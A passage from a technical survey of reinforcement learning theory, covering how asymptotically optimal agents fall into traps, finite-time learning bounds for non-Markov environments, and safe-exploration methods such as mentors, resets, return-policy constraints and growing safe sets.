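Algorithms with sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs also fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues consider their own result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

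### The version for weakly optimal agents

A weakly optimal agent only has to bring its average value gap to zero, so it can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. The theorem for these agents is therefore that, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. "Regularly" here means in a share of all steps that stays above some positive number.

If the cellar door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a strongly optimal robot must eventually go through it, but a weakly optimal one can stay in the kitchen forever.

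The published proof of the weak version is incomplete for courses of more than one step. It shows that the agent cannot regularly be one step short of completing a course, but then assumes this can happen only finitely many times. An agent might start a long course less and less often and never finish it, without affecting its average gap.

A more direct argument repairs the proof for short courses. Suppose the agent's value is 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$. A heaven 68 steps away is worth about 0.505, so an agent that never goes there has less than the optimal value at the start of the course, every time the situation occurs. Beyond 68 steps, heaven is worth less than 0.5, and weak optimality alone does not seem to require the agent to finish the course.

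The difficulty does not arise when a fatal action is available at every step. The argument then also covers agents that are optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, because an agent with a positive chance of giving up the action would keep a positive expected gap.

### How quickly random exploration kills

Some agents explore by acting at random on a fixed share of steps. For these we can calculate the danger directly, without the No Heaven Assumption. Suppose there are two actions, one of which is always fatal, and the agent chooses at random on 1% of steps. It then takes the fatal action with probability at least 0.005 per step, so its probability of surviving $n$ steps is at most

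$$0.995^n.$$

This bound halves about every 138 steps and is below 0.7% after 1,000 steps. The bound holds no matter how much the agent has learned, because the random choices don't depend on what it knows.

AIQI, Kim and Lee's model-free agent, explores this way. If it has two actions and acts at random on one step in 10,000, the bound halves about every 13,900 steps.

Traps that require a precise sequence of actions usually take far longer to reach. If destruction takes ten particular actions in a row, an agent with two actions and 1% random exploration might complete the sequence only about once in $10^{23}$ steps. Such an agent could be safe for all practical purposes, although its destruction is still certain in the limit.

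Reducing exploration over time helps only if it falls quickly. Suppose one of two actions is fatal. If the agent explores at a rate of $1/t$, its probability of surviving $n$ steps is at most about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or 0.06% after a million steps. At a rate of $1/t^2$, it survives forever with probability about 36%, provided it never chooses the fatal action when it is not exploring. But the expected number of exploratory steps is then finite, so the agent cannot keep trying everything.

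*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes a related distinction between the average chance of catastrophe and the total chance. If the chance of catastrophe at step $t$ is $1/t$, the average chance per step goes to zero over time, while the total chance that a catastrophe has happened goes to 1.

Even an exploration rate of $1/t$ is too low for asymptotic optimality in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent exploring at this rate can miss anything that becomes visible only at exponentially spaced times. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of random explorations at those steps is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$ in total.

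### Whether the class is too wide

A reader of Cohen's forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* pointed out that the class of all computable environments includes worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader suggested that someone who knows the laws will not change doesn't need to explore everything. Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" they will not change, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

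A much smaller class can be just as dangerous. Suppose it contains only two environments, identical except that the sealed cellar gives 0 per step in one and 1 per step in the other. If the cellar is good, staying in the kitchen forever leaves a lasting gap of 0.1, so the agent must enter with probability 1. The two environments look the same until the agent enters, so it also enters with probability 1 if the cellar is bad.

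The width of the class matters more when a single attempt is unlikely to be fatal. If an action kills the agent with probability 0.01 and otherwise has no effect, an agent with a short list of hypotheses may learn after a few attempts that the action is useless, and stop. An agent that considers all computable environments always has a hypothesis in which the next attempt leads to heaven. A narrower class therefore helps only if it excludes the hypotheses that would lead the agent into danger, and excluding them requires knowledge of the environment.

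### Whether the criterion is at fault

An agent is asymptotically optimal only if its behavior approaches optimal in every environment in the class, however improbable that environment is. As a child, one researcher wondered whether he could fly by leaping from somewhere high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

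Leike observed in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments and that finding a better one is an open problem.

The obvious alternative is Bayes-optimality, which weighs a possible gain by its probability. Cohen and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 0.9$. A safe action gives 0.5 per step. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The prior probability of each $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ is $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$, and with the remaining probability of one half, the risky action always gives 0.

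At step 0, trying the risky action once and reverting to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, which is better than never exploring. If the agent tries the risky action again at step 100 and receives no reward, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from staying safe, so the agent stops exploring. The paper considers this reasonable in view of its theorem.

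The example also shows that the paper's introduction overstates the results by applying them to any agent that cannot rule out a computable environment in advance. AIXI rules out none of them, but it is Bayes-optimal rather than asymptotically optimal, so it may stop exploring.

In the forum discussion, another reader asked why the paper does not simply recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so we can infer little from Bayes-optimality alone about how much an agent will explore or learn. For example, the dogmatic prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* can keep a Bayes-optimal agent from ever leaving a poor policy. A Bayes-optimal agent can be cautious, but whether it is cautious about the right things depends on its prior.

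### What "incapacitated" covers

The theorem allows for an asymptotically optimal agent that avoids destruction because it is incapacitated, meaning it has no way to destroy itself. A chess program that can only choose moves on a board is incapacitated in this sense from the start. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit such a program, but they argue that it does suit an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, because losing every means of self-destruction would involve a huge loss of ability. They point out that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-harm.

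This argument depends on how the danger disappears. Suppose an action destroys the agent with probability $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t$ and is otherwise harmless. This risk eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so destruction becomes inaccessible by the formal definition. An agent that takes the action on every step survives forever with probability one half. It has lost no ability, but its environment has become safer. Destruction could also become inaccessible because someone installed a guard rail. The theorem's alternative to destruction therefore includes good outcomes as well as crippling ones, and the result is most worrying where dangers persist and the agent needs its freedom of action.

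### Whether an agent can stop near the maximum

The proof does not require an agent to keep exploring if its value approaches 1, because it has nothing better left to find. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could give an agent near-maximal rewards forever and build it to recognise this and stop exploring, which they say would basically amount to freezing its policy. The asymptotically optimal agents they review, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, have no such rule and still try everything.

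Exact optimality requires an agent to close even a small gap to the maximum value. An agent that earns 0.999 on every step still has a gap of 0.001 in any environment where an untried action leads to heaven. But if the guarantee allows a tolerance of 0.1, an agent whose value stays above 0.9 can stop exploring without violating it. AIQI has such a guarantee but keeps exploring because its exploration rate is fixed.

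Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, turn high rewards into a reason for caution. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their Bayesian agent also considers a reward of $-L$ possible. If a new course of action has a probability $p$ of leading to $-L$ forever, its value is at most

$$1-(L+1)p.$$

With $L = 999$, an agent that expects 0.9 from familiar behaviour will reject any new course with more than a one in 10,000 chance of this outcome. It cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it also passes up harmless improvements. It gives up asymptotic optimality for safety and leaves exploration to trusted mentors.

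### Consequences for safe exploration

Cohen and colleagues tested three asymptotically optimal designs, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, on a $10 \times 10$ grid. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. The agents could only approximate the ideal planning that the theory assumes, and they explored until they fell into traps.

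The paper concludes that safe exploration researchers must first decide what to guarantee, because the familiar goals are unsuitable. It especially criticizes the ergodicity assumption. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often performs only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed as if every mistake were recoverable may fail catastrophically when some are not.

They propose that a trusted mentor do the exploring and that the agent aim to perform at least as well as the mentor. They compare this to how parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic ("Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not") until the child knows which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

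Later work has mostly accepted the theorem and looked for ways to keep agents safe despite it. Ebtekar and Cohen start from the premise that an agent must explore every finite sequence of actions to be sure of learning an optimal policy, and that it cannot guarantee its safety in fully general environments without outside guidance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* describes theoretical work on irreversible costs as still limited and asking for help as the most common approach. It adds that the agent also needs a way to decide when to ask.

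## Finite-time bounds for general environments

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in recoverable environments, but their theorem gives no rate. Bounding the learning time requires further assumptions, because a learner that can undo every mistake may still take far too long to find the information it needs.

### Hidden information without traps

Suppose the code of the two-button lock described earlier has $n$ binary digits. Each press completes at most one new attempt, and a failed attempt rules out only one of the $2^n$ codes. If all codes are equally likely, the learner needs at least about $2^{n-1}$ presses on average, whatever order it tries them in. For $n = 20$, that is about half a million presses.

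The search takes this long because the learner cannot see the state of the lock. If a display showed how many of the latest presses match the beginning of the code, the lock would be an MDP with 21 states. Since there are only two buttons, a wrong press would reveal the correct digit, and the learner would then have to re-enter at most the digits it already knew. It could open the lock within 230 presses. Without the display, the lock is a POMDP with the same 21 states, so even a small POMDP can take exponentially long to learn.

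Hidden information can also make learning impossible. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, describes a POMDP with two buttons, where one gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the learner never sees the reward. The learner can switch buttons at every step, so there is no trap, but its observations never help it tell which button is better. As with heaven and hell, the regrets in the two possible environments add up to the length of the run. Kosoy restores a regret bound for finite MDPs by requiring that some experiment of limited expected length can estimate the reward. In the usual set-up for general environments, the learner sees every reward.

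*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) notes that a decision process with arbitrary dependence on the history is not PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct). This means that no fixed number of steps is enough to get close to the optimum with high probability in every such process. Results with a rate therefore assume some other structure in place of the Markov property. For example, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) assumes that different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different observations. The lock violates this assumption because it looks the same in every state until it opens.

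### A finite list of environments

One way to limit what can stay hidden is to give the learner a list of $N$ candidate environments, one of which is the true one. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, put no restriction on the candidates, which may depend on the whole history and contain traps. They count a step as an error if the learner's value gap at that step is larger than $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning) makes at most on the order of

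$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

errors, up to smaller logarithmic factors. (The paper does not normalise values to lie between 0 and 1, so its formula has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator.)

MERL cannot estimate transition probabilities by counting, because no history repeats. It tests forecasts of reward instead:

1. It looks for two remaining candidates that disagree as much as possible about the reward some policy will earn over the next effective horizon. It considers only policies that are optimal for one of the remaining candidates.
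2. If they disagree by more than $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows this policy for the whole horizon and compares the reward with both forecasts.
3. Otherwise, it takes one step of the optimal policy for the first remaining candidate. This is nearly optimal, because all the candidates roughly agree.

The true environment's forecast errors average out to zero. In each test, at least one of the two chosen candidates is wrong by more than $\varepsilon/8$ in a known direction, so its errors add up over many tests until MERL removes it. The proof is difficult mainly because a single test is not enough to identify which of the two was wrong.

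The constants in the explicit bound are so large that with two candidates, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it allows roughly 20 trillion errors. The linear dependence on $N$, however, is unavoidable in general. Lattimore and colleagues show this with a class of small MDPs in which one of $N$ actions is slightly better than the rest. The 20-digit locks are another example, since there are about a million candidates and the agent makes an error on almost every press until the lock opens.

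For other classes the bound is much too pessimistic. The number of candidates needed to cover all MDPs with $S$ states grows exponentially with $S$, but the number of errors a good learner makes grows at most quadratically. Unlike a failed attempt at the lock, which rules out one code, a single observed transition can rule out many MDPs.

A variant of MERL also handles infinite classes that are compact. Here, compact means that for any tolerance, finitely many groups cover the class, and within each group the environments' values differ by at most that tolerance. The number of groups then replaces $N$ in the bound. Classes that are not compact, such as the class of all computable environments, have no finite bound in general.

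MERL's guarantee holds in environments with traps, but only because it counts errors along the learner's own history. In the heaven and hell example, a learner can make at most one error, on the first step. Suppose MERL has two candidate environments, one in which the sealed cellar gives 0 per step and one in which it gives 1. Their values differ most for the policy of entering the cellar, so MERL enters immediately. If the cellar gives 0, MERL loses 0.9 on every later step without making another error.

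Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes the best way to minimise errors is to enter a trap immediately. They consider this a failure of the criterion rather than of MERL, which does not seek out traps for this purpose. However, their theorem guarantees only a bound on the number of errors.

### Optimism with a few candidates

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler method. The learner picks the candidate environment with the highest optimal value and follows the optimal policy for it. When an observation contradicts this candidate, the learner discards it and picks the one with the highest optimal value among those still consistent with its observations.

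For example, suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step in a hall. One 50-step corridor leads to a room on the left and another to a room on the right, and the robot earns nothing in the corridors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot has three candidates:

| Candidate | Reward in the left room | Reward in the right room | Best value from the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
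| C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Suppose C is true. The robot first believes A and walks to the left room, where it finds no reward and discards A. Under B, crossing to the right room is now worth 0.33, compared with 0.30 for returning to the hall and staying there. The robot therefore crosses, finds nothing, discards B, and returns to the hall, where it stays. It has walked for 200 steps and lost about 100 units of reward. At a tolerance of 0.01, it was in error on about 150 of those steps.

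With $N$ deterministic candidates, Sunehag and Hutter prove that the number of errors is at most

$$(N-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the robot, this is $2 \times 460.5 = 921$. The proof uses the fact that if the current hypothesis is not contradicted within one effective horizon, the learner collects the reward it predicted. No candidate predicted more, so this reward is at least what the true environment allows, apart from the small share of discount weight beyond the horizon. Errors can therefore occur only in the last 460 or so steps before a contradiction, and there are at most $N-1$ contradictions. The learner may keep a false hypothesis forever, but only if the rewards keep matching the hypothesis's predictions, in which case the learner is acting optimally.

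Now suppose both rooms lock behind the robot. It goes left as before and stays there with no reward. The trap reduces its errors from 150 to about 50, because it has no better action once the door closes, but the robot loses 0.5 per step for the rest of the run.

Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge this weakness, noting that an agent can achieve optimality from then on by destroying itself, and that the bounds are more meaningful in value-stable environments. As a precaution, they suggest that the agent first rule out every action that would lead to disaster in any candidate, then choose optimistically among the rest. The robot would then stay in the hall, even if A were true. In heaven and hell, the precaution rules out both actions, so the agent has to reconsider them.

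For stochastic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* uses a likelihood test like Ryabko and Hutter's, removing a candidate when its likelihood drops below a fixed fraction $z$ of the highest on the list. With probability at least $1 - z(N-1)$, the agent's value gap eventually stays below any chosen tolerance, but the theorem does not bound how long this takes.

Sunehag and Hutter also reduce the dependence on $N$ by building environments out of laws, each of which predicts only some features of the next observation. If an observation consists of 20 binary features that never change, there are about a million possible environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature. Each contradiction rules out a law and every environment that uses it. At most 20 contradictions can occur, so the bound is about 9,200 errors instead of 480 million. Laws do not help with the lock, although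 it also has 20 binary digits, because a failed attempt rules out only the code that was tried and does not rule out a value for any single digit.

### Known maps from histories to states

A designer can supply a list of maps that reduce histories to finitely many states, instead of a list of complete environments. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) assumes that at least one map on a finite list turns the environment into an MDP. The learner does not know which maps do this or what the probabilities in the resulting MDP are.

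The service station example from Dong and colleagues shows what such a map must record. When the station is free, a customer arrives with probability 1 if none of the last twelve customers waited longer than one step. If the longest wait was two steps, the probability drops to about 0.10004, and longer waits bring it closer to 0.1. A map that records only whether a customer is present therefore does not give an MDP. A better map also records how many customers the station has served since the last long wait, up to twelve, and whether the current customer has already waited.

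The paper gives an algorithm with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ steps, compared with the best policy for the best Markov map. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) improves the order to $\sqrt{T}$, the same as for an ordinary MDP. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Sunehag and Hutter describe an extension by Nguyen and colleagues (2013) to infinite sets of maps, in which the algorithm adds maps to its list one at a time.

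Even the better map of the service station is not exactly Markov, since it leaves out the tiny difference between a wait of two steps and a longer one. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) covers this case by allowing every map on the list to be only approximately Markov.

These regret bounds assume that there are no traps. The $T^{2/3}$ bound requires the MDP that the correct map produces to be weakly communicating, because the learner may act on a wrong map for a while and has to be able to recover afterwards.

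Learning is harder when the learner is not given the maps. In a regular decision process, a finite automaton that reads the history tracks everything relevant, but the learner does not know the automaton. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* credits Ronca and De Giacomo (2021) with the first online algorithm for such processes that has a polynomial bound, but calls the bound prohibitively large.

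### POMDPs without resets

A learner in a POMDP could compare policies fairly if it could return to a fixed starting point. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005) show in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* that the learner can often create an approximate starting point by itself. They assume only that the POMDP is connected, meaning that some strategy leads from any hidden state to any other with positive probability.

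They replace the reset with a homing strategy, which makes the probabilities of the hidden states nearly the same wherever the learner started, though it does not return the learner to a known state. Acting at random works in every connected POMDP, provided the learner also randomises how many actions it takes. If that number were fixed, an environment that alternates between two groups of states could end in a group that depends on where it started. If one round of homing halves the difference in hidden-state probabilities between any two starting points, ten rounds reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

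The simplest algorithm tries every policy for $t$ steps, homes after each trial, and then repeats the best policy for a long time, again homing after every $t$ steps. It then repeats this with a larger $t$. Homing takes up a share of order $(\log t)/t$ of the time spent exploiting, so the average reward approaches the optimum with probability 1. But the number of policies is very large even for small $t$. With two actions and two observations, there are about two billion deterministic policies for five steps.

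A second algorithm estimates the probabilities of short histories instead of testing each policy. The number of steps it needs to get within $2\varepsilon$ of the best average reward does not depend on the number of hidden states, but grows exponentially with the time the optimal policy needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of its long-run average. With two actions and two observations, the algorithm's formula requires roughly $10^{24}$ trials to learn about ten-step histories.

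The lock shows that some exponential dependence is unavoidable. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 whenever the learner completes the code, and then continues as before. Homing is easy, because 20 random presses erase the effect of any earlier ones, but the learner still has to search through a million codes.

The method depends on the assumption of connectedness, which excludes traps. In a building with a cellar that the robot could enter but not leave, homing at random would eventually take it there. Even-Dar and colleagues remark that without connectedness, the best one could hope for is the optimal average reward of one connected part.

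More knowledge about the POMDP allows much better rates. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar assume that the learner knows how observations depend on the hidden state and only has to learn how the state changes. In one case, their version of Thompson sampling has regret of order $\log T$.

### Adversaries with bounded memory

Research on online learning often makes no assumption about probabilities and lets an adversary choose the losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider an adversary whose loss $f_t$ at step $t$, between 0 and 1, may depend on all the learner's actions so far. The standard definition of regret compares the learner's total loss with

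$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},y),$$

where $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the learner's own actions and $y$ is a fixed alternative. This asks how well $y$ would have done at each step after the learner's own past. Policy regret instead uses

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\ldots,y),$$

the loss the learner would have had if it had chosen $y$ from the start.

Standard regret and policy regret can differ greatly when there is a trap. Suppose the adversary picks the learner's most likely first action and, if the learner takes it, sets every later loss to 1 for every action. Otherwise all losses are 0. The standard regret is zero because all actions have the same loss at each step, but with two actions the policy regret is at least about $T/2$. This is another form of the heaven and hell example, and it proves that no algorithm has sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

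Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can even achieve low standard regret by provoking the adversary into punishing all actions equally, because every alternative then looks as bad as the learner's own choice. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that the standard definition of regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the loss depends only on the current action and the previous $b$ actions. The learner takes a standard bandit algorithm and holds each action it chooses for a batch of $\tau > b$ steps. Only the first $b$ steps of each batch still depend on earlier batches. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ after $J$ choices, the policy regret is at most

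$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tb}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer choices to learn from. For the bandit algorithm EXP3, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{J}$, a batch length of order $T^{1/3}$ gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a memory of ten steps, a million steps in total and batches of 345 steps, the bound is about 87,000, or 9% of the maximum loss.

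The baseline agents in the service station failed to hold an action. The benefit of fast service appears only after a dozen quick services in a row, which takes about 120 steps when customers are rare. An agent that kept up fast service for 345 steps would usually see it.

Bounded memory excludes traps because every mistake stops affecting the environment after $b$ steps. Arora and colleagues compare this assumption with Ryabko and Hutter's requirement of rapid recovery. The guarantee is also modest because it compares the learner only with policies that always take the same action. In the lock environment, for example, always pressing 0 usually achieves nothing, so the learner can easily match it.

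### A fixed agent state

Dong and colleagues make no assumption about the environment's memory. Their agent uses a fixed rule to summarise the history as one of $S$ agent states, and keeps a table of estimated values for each state and action. The estimates start high, and each update adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience, so the agent keeps trying unfamiliar actions. Its planning horizon grows like $t^{1/5}$.

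They compare the agent with reference policies, which can be any policies at all, but the bound depends on how long each one takes to evaluate. Let $\lambda_\pi$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$, and $\lambda_\pi(h,T)$ its expected average over $T$ steps after history $h$. The averaging time $\tau_\pi$ is the smallest number for which

$$|\lambda_\pi(h,T) - \lambda_\pi| \le \frac{\tau_\pi}{T}$$

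for every history $h$ and every $T$. With $A$ actions, the regret against $\pi$ is of order

$$\bigl(\sqrt{SA}+\tau_\pi\bigr)\,T^{4/5} + \bar\Delta\,T + \tau_\pi^5,$$

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term. The distortion $\bar\Delta$ measures how much the optimal total discounted reward can differ between histories that the agent treats as the same state, for planning horizons of at least $\tau_\pi$. The number of states in the environment does not appear in the bound, and may be infinite.

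If the distortion is zero, regret is sublinear, but the bound becomes informative very late. With two states, two actions and an averaging time of 10, it falls below $T$ only after about $5 \times 10^{16}$ steps. After a million steps, the planning horizon is still only about 15. Dong and colleagues describe such bounds as very weak predictors of actual performance, and their simulation gave good results with a smoother schedule. They suspect that a better design could improve the rate from $T^{4/5}$ to $T^{2/3}$.

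Distortion is a serious problem even in the paper's own example. The agent sees only whether a customer is present, so it treats a station with a perfect reputation and one with a ruined reputation as the same state. Rebuilding the reputation takes about 120 steps, during which the station earns about \$0.05 per step instead of \$0.50. Over long horizons, the optimal totals from these two starting points therefore differ by about \$54. This makes the term $\bar\Delta T$ far larger than any possible regret, so the theorem does not explain why the agent succeeded in the simulation. With the richer map described earlier, the distortion would be close to zero.

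The averaging time also determines how the bound applies when there are traps, because the inequality has to hold after every history. In the building with the sealed cellar, staying in the kitchen gives 0.9 per step, but a robot that is already in the cellar gets 0 whatever its policy. The policy of staying in the kitchen therefore has an infinite averaging time, and the bound does not apply to it. Every policy with a finite averaging time has a long-run average of 0 in this building, so a robot that walks straight into the cellar does as well as any of them.

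### Current rates and the treatment of traps

Recent bounds for a single run have improved the rates for MDPs but still require that the learner can recover from mistakes. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies a learner that runs forever without resets and seeks the lowest regret possible in each MDP. The paper assumes that the MDP is communicating, which excludes traps. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a regret bound for MDPs in which the optimal action is unique in every state.

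*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives the first optimal worst-case regret bound for average reward that also shrinks when the environment is less random. The bound depends on the span, which is infinite if the environment contains a trap.

The table compares the main results for environments that need not be MDPs in what the learner observes.

| Structure assumed | Guarantee | Treatment of traps |
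|---|---|---|
| $N$ arbitrary environments (Lattimore and colleagues) | errors of order $N/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma))$, up to logarithms | counts errors only along the learner's own history |
| $N$ deterministic environments (Sunehag and Hutter) | at most $(N-1)\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ errors | counts errors only along the learner's own history |
| List of maps, at least one of them Markov (*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*) | regret of order $T^{2/3}$, later improved to $\sqrt{T}$ | assumes a weakly communicating MDP for the $T^{2/3}$ bound |
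| Connected POMDP (Even-Dar and colleagues) | near-optimal average reward after a time exponential in the optimal policy's horizon | assumes that every hidden state can reach every other |
| Losses that depend on the last $b$ actions and the current one (Arora and colleagues) | policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against constant actions | limits the effect of every mistake to $b$ steps |
| Fixed agent state (Dong and colleagues) | regret of order $T^{4/5}$, plus distortion times $T$ | gives no guarantee against policies whose average a trap can lower |

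## Resets, prior knowledge and weaker standards of success

A designer who cannot assume a forgiving environment or provide a mentor can still avoid the impossibility argument by removing one of its other premises. Resets give the learner more than one run. Prior knowledge rules out some environments in the class, or gives the learner evidence about a trap before reaching it. A weaker standard of success drops the comparison with a policy that knew the environment from the start.

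### What resets buy

With resets, a trap can hold the learner no longer than the rest of the current episode. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Go, where a learner can get back to an earlier position by starting a new game and replaying the same moves. This gives the game a form of ergodicity. Researchers often cut tasks that have no natural end, such as Minecraft, into episodes for training.

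Repetition also lets a designer measure small risks, but a risk that looks negligible per episode may not be negligible over one long run. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 episodes without an accident. If the risk were 0.1% per episode, the chance of this happening would be just under 5%, so the designer can be fairly confident that the risk is no higher than 0.1%. But at that level of risk, a deployment as long as 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of ending in an accident.

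Training in episodes can even teach a robot to enter a trap. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.9 for each step in the kitchen, and a single reward of 1 for entering the sealed cellar, with nothing afterwards. In episodes of 100 steps, the best policy stays in the kitchen for 99 steps and enters the cellar on the last one, which earns 90.1 instead of the 90 from staying in the kitchen throughout. A robot that follows this policy in a deployment without resets earns nothing after step 100.

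The usual practice is to train with resets and then freeze the policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and argue that it only delays the problem of learning in deployment. Simulators model friction and mass slightly wrong, real robots wear out, and the agent's own actions change the situations it faces next. Plaut and colleagues likewise argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations that its laboratory training did not contain. More training episodes cannot teach a robot to avoid a trap, such as a sealed cellar, that is missing from the simulator.

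Some deployed systems use switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in the live market, as a partial substitute for resets. Behdin and colleagues describe a system at the ride-hailing company Lyft that kept learning how to match drivers with riders while in operation, and Lyft validated it with these experiments. The comparison is fair only if the effects of one policy fade soon after the other takes over. A policy that permanently drove customers away would distort the results for both.

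### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the learner explore an MDP that may contain traps, as long as it can probably get home again. The learner starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. Someone may recall it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

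$$\Pr(\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ back to the home state}) \ge \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance and the learner's uncertainty about the MDP. The learner then picks the $\delta$-safe policy expected to yield the most reward and new information.

This definition concerns policies because a list of safe states would not be enough. If a bridge has a 2% risk of collapsing under the robot at each crossing, one round trip is safe at a level of 0.9, but six are not. The definition also requires the same return policy to be used whichever MDP is the real one. If one of two doors leads home and the other leads nowhere, a way home certainly exists, but a robot that cannot tell the doors apart does not know which one to take.

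Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that is efficient to check. The stricter condition uses the average of all the MDPs in the belief and subtracts a penalty for uncertain moves. Without the penalty, the average MDP can overstate the chance of getting home. Suppose the only way home is over a step, and there is a 0.8 probability that the robot is able to climb it. If the step is too high, trying again does not help, so the true chance of getting home is 0.8. In the average MDP, however, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps trying always gets home.

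The penalty corrects this. It is $2p(1-p)$ per attempt for a move that works with probability $p$, which here gives 0.32. In the average MDP, the move takes an expected 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of getting home is 0.6. The method overestimates the risk by a factor of two, so it is cautious but still safe.

They tested the method on a height map of two square kilometres of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

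| Required safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, the rover that accepted the most risk learned nearly five times as much as the one that accepted the least. A safety level of 1 was impossible on this terrain.

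The safety level is also weaker than it looks, because the algorithm replans at every step and applies the requirement to each plan separately. If 100 plans in a row each carried the maximum allowed risk of 2%, and the risks were independent, the robot would have only a 13% chance of getting through them all.

### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives a guarantee for the whole run but assumes more. The learner knows exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe. Each state $s$ has a safety value $r(s)$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$, and the learner can take noisy measurements of this value in its current state. It starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe and can move around in.

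The key assumption is that safety changes smoothly. The values of two states at distance $d$ differ by at most $Ld$, and the learner knows $L$. If it has measured $r(s')$ to within $\varepsilon$, it can therefore classify a state $s$ as safe without visiting it, provided that

$$r(s') - \varepsilon - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

For example, with $h = 2$, $L = 1$ per metre and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a value of 5 shows that everything within 2.5 metres is safe. The learner can now get evidence about a dangerous place before entering it, which was not possible in the impossibility argument.

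The algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to its set only if the state meets three conditions:

1. The measurements so far show that it is safe.
2. The learner can reach it in one step from the current set.
3. A path through states it has classified as safe leads back to the current set.

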